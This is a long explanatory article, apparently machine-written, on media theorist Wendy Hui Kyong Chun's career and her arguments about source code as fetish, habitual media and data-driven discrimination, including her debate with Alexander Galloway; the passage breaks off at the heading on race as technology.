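# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's influence on software studies and critical data studies

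## Wendy Chun and the two fields she influenced

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (born 1969) is a Canadian media theorist who trained first as an engineer and then as a literary scholar. She writes about software, computer networks and data, and her work is read in two young fields that she did not found or name. Software studies is the study of software as a cultural and political object. Critical data studies is the study of how people make and use data, and whom this serves or harms.

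Chun's part in both fields rests on a handful of arguments. She holds that people treat source code as a fetish, crediting it with a power that comes from the social and material relations around it. She also holds that media matter most once their use has become habit. She treats homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, as an assumption that network designers chose but did not have to make. And she argues that machine learning tends to repeat the past because engineers train and test it on old records.

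### Training, posts and books

In 1992, Chun completed a bachelor's degree in systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. She had meant from the start to study English literature as well, and became more determined to do so after December 1989, when a gunman in Montreal separated the men from the women in an engineering classroom and shot the women. According to the Guggenheim Foundation's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, she turned to the humanities for help with questions she could not answer from her engineering textbooks. She earned a doctorate in English at Princeton, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* dates to 1999. She then taught at Brown University for almost twenty years and became professor and chair of its Department of Modern Culture and Media.

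Chun's engineering training shows in her method. She told Simon Fraser University that she usually starts with a technical artefact and its defaults, the settings that apply when nobody chooses otherwise. She argues that these defaults already contain social prejudices, so a critic who looks closely enough at a machine will find social questions there, and sometimes the beginnings of an answer. She does not think that technology determines society. The critic Seb Franklin, writing on her first two books, also credits her engineering degree for the way she combines the archives of critical theory and the history of technology with close analyses of hardware and software.

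Chun left Brown in 2018 for Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver. The Government of Canada (2018) had named her Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media, one of 24 posts meant to bring scholars from abroad to mark the country's 150th anniversary. About 42 per cent of the holders were, like Chun, returning Canadians. Each chair was funded for seven years, without renewal, at either $350,000 or $1 million a year, according to University Affairs' *Government reveals list of Canada 150 Research Chairholders*. In an interview for Simon Fraser University's *From the Ivy League to SFU* (2026), Chun said she moved because, after two decades in private American universities, she wanted to teach in a public system like the one that had educated her. At Simon Fraser she founded the Digital Democracies Institute, which brings humanists and data scientists together.

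The Canada 150 scheme wound down in 2025, and Chun now has a successor post. She became a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Critical Algorithmic Studies on 13 May 2026, according to SFU News' *SFU’s Canada Research Chairs to advance study of stem cells* (2026). Tier 1 is the senior grade in Canada's permanent research chair programme. As chair, she plans to have humanities scholars lead the building of AI projects, with computer scientists, social scientists and artists as partners. Some notices from later in 2026 still give her the older title.

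MIT Press published all four of her monographs:

- In *Control and Freedom* (2006), Chun asked how the internet, a medium that exposes its users to constant surveillance, came to market as a technology of freedom.
- In *Programmed Visions* (2011), she asked how the computer became a model for understanding government, markets and memory, and why people believe in what she calls programmability, the idea that instructions can shape the future and that stored data allow us to calculate it.
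- In *Updating to Remain the Same* (2016), she asked what happens to "new" media when they stop being new and their use becomes automatic.
- In *Discriminating Data* (2021), she asked whether discrimination by data systems is a fault in otherwise sound tools or a consequence of the methods themselves.

The Guggenheim Foundation groups Chun's first three books as a trilogy on the internet's emergence as a mass medium that nonetheless addresses each user personally. She won a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2017 with a proposal to study how categories of race, gender, class and sexuality persist and change under data analytics, which is recognisably the subject of her fourth book. The main focus of her work shifted from software to data at roughly that time.

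### Software studies

Scholars had written about software before anyone proposed a field for studying it. In a 1993 essay, for example, the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler argued that there is no software, because every program reduces to hardware operations. Lev Manovich, a theorist of digital media, proposed the field in *The Language of New Media* (2001).

Manovich divided digital media into two layers. The cultural layer includes the encyclopaedia, the short story, plot and point of view, while the computer layer includes sorting and matching, variables and data structures. Because people now make, store and distribute culture on computers, Manovich expected the computer layer to gradually reshape the cultural one. For example, when a film archive's owners turn it into a database, viewers can search and recombine films they once watched from beginning to end. Earlier media theorists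 such as Marshall McLuhan had no vocabulary for this, and Manovich advised scholars to look for one in computer science. He called this a move "from media theory to software theory", and he used the name "software studies" for the work that would follow.

The proposal changed what a critic had to examine. Scholars of new media mostly described interfaces and their effects on users. They might write about a search engine's results page and the habits it encourages. A software studies scholar would ask how the ranking program orders the results and what its programmers had to assume about relevance to write it. Two neighbouring approaches grew up at about the same time. In critical code studies, scholars read the text of programs closely, as a literary critic reads a poem. In platform studies, they examine software together with the particular hardware it runs on, such as a games console.

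The first software studies workshop met in 2006, and two years later Matthew Fuller edited *Software Studies: A Lexicon*, a collection of short essays on terms such as "algorithm", "loop" and "source code". Fuller, Manovich and Noah Wardrip-Fruin launched a book series at MIT Press in 2009, according to MIT News' *The MIT Press relaunches the Software Studies series*. Its books range from a study by Nick Montfort and his co-authors of a one-line program that prints an endless maze to Benjamin Bratton's *The Stack*, which treats planetary computation as a single accidental structure. Chun's *Programmed Visions* came out in the series in 2011. The field's journal, *Computational Culture*, published its first issue the same year, and Jentery Sayers reviewed Chun's book in the journal.

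Chun's first essay on software, from 2005, is older than the workshop, the lexicon and the series, but she was never a comfortable member of the movement. Manovich had hoped that computer science would supply critics with their terms. Chun suspected that critics who look to code for the hidden truth of digital media repeat a mistake programmers already make, which is the core of her argument about code as a fetish. Manovich later qualified his call in *Software Takes Command* (2013), conceding that his 2001 statement had treated computer science as a kind of absolute truth, when it is itself part of culture. This is close to Chun's position, although the agreement alone does not prove that he took it from her.

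### Critical data studies

Critical data studies, the second field, began later, as a protest against the claims made for "big data." By the end of the 2000s, companies and many scientists were using that phrase both for data collections too large for older methods and for the hope that size would make up for other defects. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, expressed that hope most boldly in 2008. He argued that with enough data, correlation would be sufficient, and researchers could stop asking why people behave as they do as long as they could measure the behavior.

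danah boyd and Kate Crawford set out the most widely read reply in "Critical Questions for Big Data" (2012). They objected that large datasets are no more objective than small ones, since somebody has to decide what to record and how to clean it. Numbers also lose meaning outside the setting that produced them: two people who message each other often may be close friends or may merely share an office. They added an objection about ethics, that public access to a post does not amount to the writer's consent to become a research subject. Their example from Twitter shows how such problems accumulate. Very few researchers could see the full stream of public posts. Most worked with samples of perhaps one or ten per cent, without knowing how the company had drawn them, and then wrote about "Twitter users" or even about "people".

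The name came from geography two years later, when Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher called for a "critical data studies" in a 2014 essay. Its seven points included the claims that data are never raw, that big data has a history, and that communities can gather "counter-data" to contest official pictures of themselves. In the same year Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault proposed the "data assemblage" as the field's unit of analysis. The term covers everything that goes into producing and circulating a dataset, from hardware and file formats to laws, budgets, institutions and markets. On this view, a census includes the categories on the form and the politics that put them there, as well as the table of results. In 2016 Andrew Iliadis and Federica Russo introduced a collection of papers under the new name in the journal *Big Data & Society*.

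Critical data studies began independently of Chun, whose book on the subject, *Discriminating Data*, came out in 2021, seven years after Dalton and Thatcher's essay. She connected the field to software studies. Her 2011 definition of programmability had already combined a belief in instructions, which concerns software, with a belief that stored records reveal the future, which concerns data. Scholars who start from Kitchin and Lauriault's idea of the data assemblage tend to ask who made a dataset and under what conditions. In *Discriminating Data*, Chun asks more about what analysts do with the records afterwards, and why their methods treat similarity and past behaviour as the natural basis for prediction.

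### Posts, honours and citations

Chun gained some formal say over the direction of software studies in 2022, when MIT Press relaunched its series with her, Winnie Soon, Jichen Zhu and the founding editor Wardrip-Fruin as editors. In *Software Studies, Revisited*, published in *Computational Culture*, the four looked back at the series since 2009 and discussed why the field was still necessary (Chun, Soon and colleagues, 2022). According to MIT News, the new series is meant to move past broad statements about software and draw on mathematics, critical race theory, software art and queer theory. This programme closely matches Chun's own work, since she had been writing about race and sexuality on the internet since her first book. But four people drew it up, and much of the humanities had moved in the same direction by 2022. Chun also edits *Sensing Media*, a Stanford University Press series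 on media and the senses, with Shane Denson.

Chun's honours have come mostly from the humanities at large. Besides the Guggenheim, she has held fellowships from the American Council of Learned Societies and the American Academy in Berlin. The Royal Society of Canada elected her to its Academy of the Arts and Humanities in 2022, according to its profile *Prof. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, and the British Academy has since made her an international fellow. Peers nominate fellows, so these elections are decent evidence of her reputation among senior scholars, but weaker evidence of her reputation among working researchers in either field, most of whom have no vote.

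McKenzie Wark, a media theorist at the New School in New York, introduces 21 thinkers for the present century in *General Intellects* (2017), including Chun, who has a chapter alongside Judith Butler, Donna Haraway and Paul Gilroy. Most of the others are known for philosophy, feminism or political theory. Wark included Chun and Alexander Galloway for their work on computing, which suggests that by 2017 a writer could expect general readers of theory to want some account of software.

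Chun's recent work is moving towards generative AI and its politics. She gave a keynote in Berlin in September 2025 under the title HKW's *Technofascism* (2025)|

In July 2026 Chun lectured in Germany on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In her abstract, in Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026), she describes them as a "posthuman writing technology" and compares the way engineers model language with older theories of literacy. She rejects the common view that engineers build a system and humanists add the ethics afterwards. She also has a short book due with five co-authors. *Data Fluencies* (Adams, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2027) combines critical reading, data analysis and art-making as ways for communities to counter algorithmic discrimination and surveillance. Booksellers' dates for it range from November 2026 to January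 2027.

Citation counts, which record how many later works refer to a book or article, need careful handling as a measure of Chun's influence. Databases that index mainly journals miss many of the monographs and edited volumes in which humanities scholars cite one another. Google Scholar includes more of these, but also student theses and duplicate entries. The larger difficulty is that all references count equally. One scholar may use Chun's 2008 essay on code as a fetish to analyse a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Another may cite the essay to argue that she misunderstands compilers, and a third may list it in a footnote on the growth of software studies without discussing it. Wark's chapter would also count as one citation, although Wark both admires Chun's account of software and disputes part of it.

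## 2005 to 2020: the argument over source code

Chun opened the argument in *On Software, or the Persistence of Visual Knowledge* (2005) by describing software as "a functional analog to ideology". She used ideology in the sense of the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who defined it as a representation of people's imaginary relation to the real conditions of their lives. An operating system, the program that runs a computer's other programs, gives users this kind of imaginary relation to their hardware. They see desktops and recycling bins instead of transistors, and folder names such as "My Documents" encourage them to think of the computer as their own. Users know that a folder on a screen is not a real folder, but they still treat it as one. Chun borrowed the idea that ideology survives in what people do, whatever they believe, from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

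Chun acknowledged that the likeness is formal, and it does not show that using a particular operating system changes anyone's politics. She gave it more substance with a history of how software came to stand between people and machines.

### The women who programmed ENIAC

In 1946 there was no software, so the operators of ENIAC, the first working general-purpose electronic computer, rewired it for each new problem. Six women planned and did the wiring: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Elizabeth Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. They started at a subprofessional grade, and some had to gain further qualifications to keep their posts. As programming became better paid, men moved into it.

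Chun was interested in how orders were given in these early computing rooms. At Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, a male analyst sat at the output of the Colossus machine and called out changes to a member of the women's naval service, who made them. Grace Hopper, a mathematician whom the US Navy assigned to the Mark I computer, remembered that when she first met its designer, Howard Aiken, he wanted the coefficients of a mathematical series by Thursday. She had no idea what was going on and said "Yes, Sir". According to Chun, software came into being when men stopped giving such commands to a "girl" and gave them to a machine. Programming languages kept the imperative form and the military assumption that an order, once given, is carried out.

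This is a suggestive account of where the imperatives came from, but recipes and knitting patterns also consist of imperatives, so the grammar alone is not evidence of a naval origin. The evidence about status is firmer. Historians had begun to recognize the ENIAC operators as some of the first programmers. Chun agreed but thought this was not enough, because calling the women programmers leaves in place the idea that programming is mastery and that carrying out instructions hardly matters. She wanted to know why people place so little value on execution, the running of the program.

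Later programming languages took programmers further from the machine. FORTRAN, which IBM promoted in the 1950s, let scientists write something like algebra and leave the machine's own instructions to a compiler. With data abstraction, a later method, programmers deliberately hid the inner workings of one part of a program from the others. John Guttag, one of its pioneers, argued that knowing too much is often worse than knowing too little. Chun concluded that programmers came to feel more powerful while their actual control over the machine weakened.

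### Galloway's reply

Alexander Galloway, a media theorist at New York University, replied to Chun in a 2006 article, "Language Wants to Be Overlooked", and later made it a chapter of *The Interface Effect* (2012). He organized the whole chapter around her sentence about ideology, discussing the word "analog" first and then "functional".

Galloway accepted much of Chun's argument, and agreed that software depends on hiding things. In Java, a programmer can mark part of a program as private, so that other parts can use its results without access to how it works. Galloway compared this with Marx's commodity, which conceals the labour that went into it. One piece of a program may come from Redmond and another from Bangalore, and nobody who uses the program can tell. But he preferred to call software an allegory of ideology. He argued that software combines an exact technical process with a misleading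 surface, and that this combination repeats a contradiction in the society around it.

The sharper disagreement was over what code does. Galloway wrote that "code is the only language that is executable" and sided with the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, who had compared code with speech acts. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words change the world only by changing what people think, whereas running code changes a machine's behaviour directly. Opponents of this view answered that both cases need a setting, since the marriage formula has no effect when an actor says it on a stage and code has no effect without hardware. Galloway replied that a shared understanding among people differs in kind from a circuit, and that treating code as a kind of utterance anthropomorphises it.

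### "Sourcery", step by step

Chun answered him, and much of the new field of software studies, in *On “Sourcery,” or Code as Fetish* (2008). She replied that writing in a programming language already anthropomorphises the machine, because it describes voltages as commands. "Sourcery" is her name for treating source code as the cause of what a computer does, and so overlooking how the code is executed. Her argument has four steps.

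The first is that no computer can run source code. A compiler, or an interpreter that does the same job as the program runs, must translate it first. Galloway had called this translation unimportant. In *Protocol* (2004), he wrote that source code is "logically equivalent" to the same code after compiling, in the way that a number is the same number in base 16 and in base 2. Chun's counter-example is the addition of two numbers. In a high-level language this takes one short line, along the lines of "sum = 1 + 2". In the assembly language of the PowerPC, a processor that Apple had used in its Macs until 2006, it takes five:

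1. Put the number 1 in register 3, one of the processor's small internal stores.
2. Put the number 2 in register 4.
3. Add the two and put the result in register 5.
4. Copy the contents of register 5 to the place in memory labelled "sum".
5. Return to the part of the program that asked for the addition.

Even these five lines are one level above the numerical instructions that the processor takes in.

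Galloway is right about the result. If the compiler works, both versions leave a 3 in the place labelled "sum", and programmers depend on this. But his comparison with number bases is a poor one. Converting a number between base 16 and base 2 loses nothing, and there is only one right answer in each direction. A compiler has to make choices that the source leaves open, such as which registers to use. Two good compilers may choose differently, and a compiler for another make of processor will produce different instructions. Nobody can recover the original text from the output either, because the programmer's comments and usually many of the names are gone.

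Chun overstates her side when she says that the equivalence between source code and compiled code depends on "a leap of faith". Engineers test compilers, and in a few cases they have also proved them correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source prescribes. Relying on the proof still requires trusting its description of the processor, but other people can inspect that description.

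Galloway's view may also have been less simple than the one Chun attacked. She quoted a passage from the 2006 article as his own view, in which an "if/then" instruction is no more mechanical in eight lines of assembly than in one line of C. In the 2012 chapter, Galloway attributes this argument to Kittler. He also says there that Chun "complicates" his reasoning, and he describes the layers of code as related, "if not entirely equivalent". He kept his main point, that code is a matter of machines first and of language second.

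In the second step, Chun argues that source code becomes a source only after the fact. A program text does nothing until it has a compiler, libraries of ready-made code, and a chip whose signals arrive in the right order. When an input to a logic gate changes, the gate briefly gives a false value, and signals in neighbouring wires can corrupt one another, so engineers have to time everything carefully to get what looks like pure logic. Someone can point back to the text and say that it caused the result only after all of this has worked. Chun therefore prefers to call code a "re-source", something people draw on. She supports this with the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that a speaker's words take effect because they repeat an established formula, and that the speaker only afterwards looks like the origin of the effect.

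The third step applies Marx's idea of the fetish. Marx argued that people credit commodities and capital with powers that belong to social relations, and Chun says they do the same with source code, whose power lies in relations among people and machines. The fourth step draws on Žižek's remarks on money. People know that a banknote is not magical, but when they buy things they act as if it were wealth itself. Programmers likewise know that source code does not run but work as if it did, and if the illusion lies in this practice, more knowledge will not remove it.

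This last step challenged a political claim by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. He held that a program without its source is a mysterious bunch of numbers, and that users become free when they can read and change the source. Chun thought the movement made source code seem more powerful than it is, though she did not dismiss the movement. She noted that John Backus, FORTRAN's chief developer, had earlier made a similar promise when he presented readable languages as the end of a "priesthood" of programmers, but programmers kept their reputation as wizards.

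The fourth step is also the hardest to test. Someone who says that a line of code "prints the total" may be under no illusion, just as someone who says that a switch turns on the light has not forgotten the power station. The word "fetish" fits only if the shorthand leads people into errors. Chun's best evidence that it does concerns critics, since several of the theorists she quotes reason straight from a program's text to its effects and treat exposing code as criticism in itself. Her larger claim, that the same habit sustains a general belief in programmability, rests on interpretation, and a reader could accept the first three steps without accepting it.

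### The working group of 2010

In February 2010, an online working group on critical code studies spent its fourth week on the first chapter of *Programmed Visions*, in which Chun had expanded the argument. The discussion, published in electronic book review's *Critical Code Studies Conference* (2011), shows how people who read code professionally responded to the idea that they might be treating it as a fetish.

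Jeremy Douglass, a scholar of digital literature, asked where the fetish stops. He argued that DNA also has its effects only as part of a larger chemical system, and that the same is true of any variable in a controlled experiment. If every partial account of a cause is a fetish, scholars could use the word to dismiss each other's knowledge, leaving no alternative except knowing everything or not engaging at all. He said that would mean "fairly good job security for priests". Chun replied that DNA was indeed another case, but that calling something a fetish is not simply a dismissal. She said fetishes can be productive because they get people thinking about how things go astray, and that critique means analysing what one believes and loves. Her answer was generous, but it addressed the tone of Douglass's question more than its substance. He had asked whether some ways of thinking about code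 are more fetishistic than others, and she did not explain how to tell.

Mark Marino, who led the discussion, asked Chun to take any piece of code, even a beginner's "Hello, world" program, and show what it would mean to interpret it without erasing execution. He did not see many examples in the chapter. Chun answered that code can be read in ways that go beyond its final function, and that she was wary only of claims that source code is everything. She did not offer a reading in reply, but elsewhere in the discussion she pointed the group back to the addition example, which is probably the closest she came to one.

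Evan Buswell, another participant, had brought a case that tested the dispute with Galloway better than the addition did. It came from a bug report that a programmer posted to an internet forum in 1987. The program in the report stores –1 as a signed integer, a type that allows negative values, and 2 as an unsigned integer, a type that does not. It then checks twice whether –1 is greater than 2, and both times the result is yes.

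The two wrong-looking answers have different causes. In the first test, the program compares the numbers directly, so the compiler follows a conversion rule and turns the signed number into an unsigned one to match the other. Buswell explained the effect with an imaginary machine that marks a negative number by putting a 1 at the front, so that –1 is 100001 and 2 is 000002. If the machine reads the first digit as part of the number instead of as a minus sign, 100001 is larger. In the second test, the programmer has explicitly asked for 2 as a signed integer. The compiler should then have compared –1 with an ordinary 2 and produced the answer no, so this result was a compiler error.

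Buswell concluded that the meaning of a piece of code depends on what the programmer intended, what the compiler's maintainers thought should happen, what the compiler produced, and how that output runs on a real machine. The second test supports Chun's point that people take what a compiler does on trust. The first supports Galloway, because the source and the compiled program agreed and the programmer's expectation was wrong. The second also supports him a little, because calling the result a compiler error assumes that source and output should be equivalent, a standard that compilers sometimes fail to meet.

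Buswell also questioned Chun's idea of the fetish, which stressed what source code hides. He suggested that the language C is a simplified picture of the kind of machine it runs on, and that such a picture can help people understand the machine as well as hide it. When Buswell asked whether programmers could work without the fetish, Chun said that for now it was, to a certain extent, inseparable from the idea of source code.

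Zurhellen (2011) applied Chun's chapter outside programming in *Critical Code Studies Conference*, her summary of the week. Her father, a builder for thirty years, blew on his fingertips each time he opened his laptop because the trackpad did not always register his thick calluses. He kept doing this even after she adjusted the settings to fix the problem. Zurhellen used the chapter to interpret his habit as a ritual, like others people perform around machines whose workings they cannot see.

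### Reviews of *Programmed Visions* and Wark's objection

The book's reviewers mostly admired it but were less sure about its description of source code as a fetish. In Rhizome's *Book Review* (2012), the reviewer thought the talk of magic, priests and fetishes seemed "overblown", though provocative. The reviewer preferred Chun's defence of "vapor", her argument that announcements, fantasies and misunderstandings are part of what software is and that critics should not dismiss them. Popular advice at the time was that people must learn to program or others would program them, and more than 250,000 people had signed up for free weekly coding lessons when the Rhizome review was written. In *Program and Be Programmed*, Zachary Loeb used Chun's argument about power to reply that programmers also submit to rules they did not make, so learning to code does not by itself give anyone control. He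 found this argument more useful than the Rhizome reviewer had, but wanted more on eugenics, which Chun treats as an early form of programmability, and on race, which she makes prominent only in the epilogue.

McKenzie Wark made the most searching criticism, first in Public Seminar's *wendy chun on software and the machine* (2015). Wark argued that religious charms and the like offer imaginary control, but "code really does control things". One could even reverse the accusation of fetishism and direct it at the critic who will not accept that code has power. Wark also saw no reason to stop at the machine if the truth of code lies in its execution, since the machine needs energy and rare minerals.

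Chun had already granted part of Wark's objection in the 2008 essay by stating that source code can do things. Something can also have real power and still be a fetish in Marx's sense. Money does buy bread, but Marx argued that it can do so only because of how people have arranged their dealings with one another. Wark's objection therefore counts more against the associations of the word "fetish" than against Chun's argument.

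Wark's deeper complaint is that labour is "curiously absent from parts of Chun's thinking". It is not absent throughout, since Chun wrote at length about the ENIAC women, who were workers. But Wark reads the same history as a series of struggles over work. Structured programming, which makes programmers build from small standard units, let managers divide up the job and in part deskill it. Software also became something that companies could own, unlike a mechanic's know-how. In Chun's telling, these changes look like effects of a structure, and it is hard to see who fought for or against them. Since Chun takes the idea of the fetish from Marx and says that the real power lies in social relations, it is fair to ask which relations she means.

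### Later uses

Chun's vocabulary and themes had appeared in several books by the end of the 2010s, though the debt is easy to overrate. The clearest trace is in Ed Finn's *What Algorithms Want* (2017). In a passage that the blog post *culture machines* (2017) quotes, Finn writes that people believe in code as a set of magical symbols and in its power as "a kind of sourcery", a word he takes from Chun in both spelling and sense. He ties this belief to a much older faith in language as an underlying order, which was also one of her themes.

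Chun's influence on Marino's *Critical Code Studies* (2020) is more doubtful. Marino (2006), also titled *Critical Code Studies*, had already proposed reading code as a text with its own rhetoric two years before the "Sourcery" essay, so he did not need Chun for the founding idea. The line that *Co-Writing with an LLM* (2025) quotes from the 2020 work, "code means more than merely what it does", would fit into Chun's replies to him in 2010, when he was asking her for examples.

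Fenwick McKelvey's *Internet Daemons* (2018) and the last part of the 2008 essay both discuss daemons, programs that run in the background without any action by the user, such as those that deliver email. Chun traced the name to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules in a physics thought experiment, and argued that a system designed to make users feel responsible for everything on the screen has to hide the processes that run without them. McKelvey also begins from Maxwell's demon but, according to a review by Michalis (2019), is interested in whether daemons rule the internet. The overlap is weak evidence that Chun influenced McKelvey, because engineers had used the name since the 1960s and had explained its origin themselves.

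Three student posts, all dated the same day in February 2016 and apparently from one seminar, discuss Chun and Galloway together. *fifth reading blog* (2016) presents Galloway's article as a response to Chun's claim about ideology. *Galloway's Weird Notion of Ideology* (2016) calls both writers "astoundingly clearer" than Kittler and says that Galloway developed Chun's ideas into something greater. *Galloway and Ideology* (2016) reads the two as a correction to Kittler, who it says was right about hardware but liable to overlook the power of software. The posts show how the exchange can be taught, but they are little evidence of how often it is.

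The argument gained a new subject in February 2025, when the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which people describe the program they want to a language model and "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in *Vibe coding*, 2025). Jin (2025), in *Vibe Coding, Interface flattening*, argues that the single prompt box feels simpler than older tools but adds more layers of translation underneath, most of them controlled by the companies that run the models. Jin relies mainly on Kittler and Galloway, and cites Chun for the point that software makes opaque operations habitual. Chun's term "sourcery" seems to be little used in this debate.

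Her first step applies more strongly to vibe coding than to compilers, because the same prompt can produce different programs on different days, so the prompt and the program are not logically equivalent. Her idea of code as a fetish is harder to apply, because people who never look at the source code are unlikely to credit it with special powers, though they may credit the prompt with them instead.

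## 2009 to 2018: habitual media, race as technology and teaching at Brown

In the "Sourcery" essay, Chun focused on what programmers and critics do, regardless of what they know. In *Updating to Remain the Same* (2016), she turns to what everyone with a phone does, which she calls habit. She sums up the argument in the book's introduction, *Habitual New Media, or Updating to Remain (Close to) the Same*: "our media matter most when they seem not to matter at all". Search engines are no longer exciting, but they have become the default way of finding things out. Friendster, an early social network, is gone, but people still "friend" each other.

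### Habit, crisis, update

Chun draws on the psychologist Wendy Wood to explain how habits work. A person starts doing something to reach a goal, repeats it, and eventually does it automatically when the surroundings prompt it. By then the person may no longer have the goal. Habits are also more specific than goals, since a person can lose weight in many ways but can satisfy a habit of eating crisps in front of the television only by doing that.

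Technology companies need their products to become habits, because a single visit is worth little to them. But people with settled habits hardly notice new products, so the companies also have to disrupt the routines they depend on. Supermarkets similarly disrupt shoppers' routines by rearranging their shelves.

Chun uses the formula "Habit + Crisis = Update". A crisis breaks a routine and requires a response, and the update replaces the routine with a slightly different one. Chun sides with the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant against the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that only a crisis produces real change. Berlant argued that crises stop producing change once they become ordinary. People then hurry from one response to the next to stay roughly where they were.

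A nurse might check a bus app every morning. After a few months, she can find the button for her route without looking. One day the app will not open because the company has found a security flaw and requires a new version. She installs it and finds that the button has moved into a menu and the app now asks for her location and permission to send alerts. For a week she taps the empty corner where the button used to be. A month later she has stopped checking the app and waits for an alert telling her to leave. She catches the same bus as before, but she now depends on a prompt she used to manage without, and the company knows where she is.

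The example also shows that the formula is loose. The company saw the flaw as the crisis and the update as the remedy, but the nurse had no problem until the update arrived. Many updates install overnight without interrupting anyone. Chun uses "crisis" for both everyday interruptions and extraordinary events, and the formula fits best when someone in authority tells people to act at once.

### The singular and plural "you"

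The message on the nurse's phone is addressed to her alone, but the company may have timed it by studying thousands of passengers with similar morning routines. Chun writes this "YOU" in capitals because the English word can mean one person or many. She contrasts it with the "we" that the historian Benedict Anderson found among newspaper readers, who could imagine the rest of the nation reading the same pages that morning. Network users act at different times, and companies address each of them separately.

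In *Big Data as Drama*, Chun (2016) explains how the shared patterns work. The retailer Target estimated whether a customer was pregnant from her purchases of vitamin supplements and unscented lotion. These purchases could reveal a pregnancy she had told nobody about, because other women had bought the same things before her. The philosopher David Hume held that habit leads people to expect the future to resemble what they have experienced, but Target's calculation relied on the experience of other people. Chun also points to a score from the credit-rating company FICO, which predicts whether patients will take their medicine partly from whether they pay for car insurance. An insurer that used the score could end up charging poor people more without asking about their income.

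Chun also makes the bolder claim that habit itself has changed and "is becoming addiction". The French philosopher Félix Ravaisson, writing in 1838, thought that habit could set people free. Someone who practises kindness with effort comes to do it with ease, and eventually needs no prompt or reward. In *The Power of Habit*, the journalist Charles Duhigg describes a loop of cue, routine and reward driven by craving, and alcoholism is one of his main examples. Chun treats the difference between the two accounts as a sign of a wider shift, in which anyone content with last year's device looks like a hoarder. But she is comparing a philosophical treatise with a popular book on self-improvement, and a difference in how two writers describe habit is poor evidence that people's habits were freer in 1838.

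Chun is more persuasive when she attacks the idea that everything in a network spreads like a virus. Her example is a well-known study of obesity based on records from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Compared with a random network, a person's risk of obesity was about 45 per cent higher if a direct contact was obese, 20 per cent higher at two steps' distance and 10 per cent higher at three. The study concluded that obesity spreads between friends. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas replied that such spread is very hard to tell apart from homophily, since friends often live in similar conditions.

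Chun prefers this second explanation because it turns attention from the first carrier to the conditions in which people form habits. But she goes too far in calling it "equally probable". If the available data can't separate two explanations, nobody knows how likely each one is.

Chun thinks a purely private network is an illusion, because networked devices work by exchanging messages that other machines can pick up. Instead of advising people to go offline, she wants them to have "the right to be vulnerable and not attacked" in public. Her example in *Big Data as Drama* is a set of YouTube videos from 2013, in which young immigrants without legal status campaigned for the DREAM Act, a bill that would have let some people who had arrived as children stay in the United States. The speakers risked deportation by giving their names and saying "I am undocumented". They told similar stories,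 often in matching T-shirts, and Chun argues that this repetition made a "we" out of separate "yous". One of the most viewed videos had 10,089 views two years later, so the campaign is a better illustration of her idea than evidence of its political force.

### Reviews of *Updating to Remain the Same*

Reviewing the book in *Times Higher Education*, Tara Brabazon (2016) called the link between economic crises and media updates "brilliant, provocative and elegant". She thought the second half much weaker, with a "fairly pedestrian" account of trolling and online shaming, and found the conclusion woolly. She also thought Chun jumps too abruptly from habit to habituation. This complaint is fair, because the introduction uses "habituation" sometimes for the dulling of attention that makes people ignore new products and sometimes for the shelter that lets them live with change. Chun's politics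 depends on the second sense.

Zara Dinnen reviewed *Updating to Remain the Same* for *Computational Culture* in 2017 under the title "habit + crisis = update, somehow", adding the last word to the book's formula. Her own book, *The Digital Banal* (2018), is about how people fail to notice how life with digital media is changing them, which is close to Chun's subject. Simone Natale (2017) wrote two pages on Chun's book in *New Media & Society*.

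Daniël de Zeeuw's *Social Media* (2017), a joint review of Chun's book and a collection on new masses, began with the picture on Chun's cover, which comes from Natalie Bookchin's video installation *Mass Ornament* (2009). The installation arranges clips of people dancing alone at home until they seem to move together. De Zeeuw thought the work captured what was at stake in both books, and it is a quick way to understand the plural "you".

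### Carolyn Pedwell and later writing on habit

Carolyn Pedwell, a cultural theorist now at Lancaster University, makes the fullest use of the book. *Revolutionary routines* (Pedwell, 2021) asks how habits help or hinder social change. In *Habit, Speculative Pragmatism, and Social Transformation*, Pedwell (2025) traces her interest in habit to earlier research on empathy and to years of insomnia, which lifted only when she stopped trying to sleep, rather than to Chun. She builds her theory mainly on Ravaisson and the American pragmatists John Dewey and William James. The chapter *Affective Habits* (Pedwell, 2021) cites Chun once in a long footnote on the scholarly return to habit.

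Chun matters more in a companion chapter on digital media, *Re-mediating the Human* (Pedwell, 2021), which adopts her claim that obsolete media persist in their users' bodies as gestures and routines. Pedwell also uses Chun to defend the importance of habit against some theorists, who hold that it no longer explains much because machine learning systems look for novelty in masses of data and make little use of any one person's routines. Pedwell accepts that one person's habits have little predictive value, but argues, following Chun, that the systems still anticipate behaviour by correlating habits across many people, as Target did with purchases of lotion and vitamins.

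Chun says that habit is turning into addiction, while Pedwell stresses what she calls its double logic, in which the same process that traps people also gives them skill and ease. Pedwell complains that much writing on networked media reduces habit to bad habits, and she argues that political change lasts only when people make new habits of it. Chun also discusses Ravaisson's view at length and ends with activists who gain strength from repetition, so the two accounts are closer than they may seem. Pedwell also extends the word "habit" to patterns that algorithms carry on without any human body. This makes the concept broader but vaguer, because it is hard to say which regular processes would not count.

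Outside academic theory, the artist Ben Grosser cites Chun's *Updating to Remain the Same* in a 2021 essay on *The Endless Doomscroller*, his endless web page of bad-news headlines. The work isolates doomscrolling, a habit many people acquired during the pandemic, by removing the news itself.

### Race as technology

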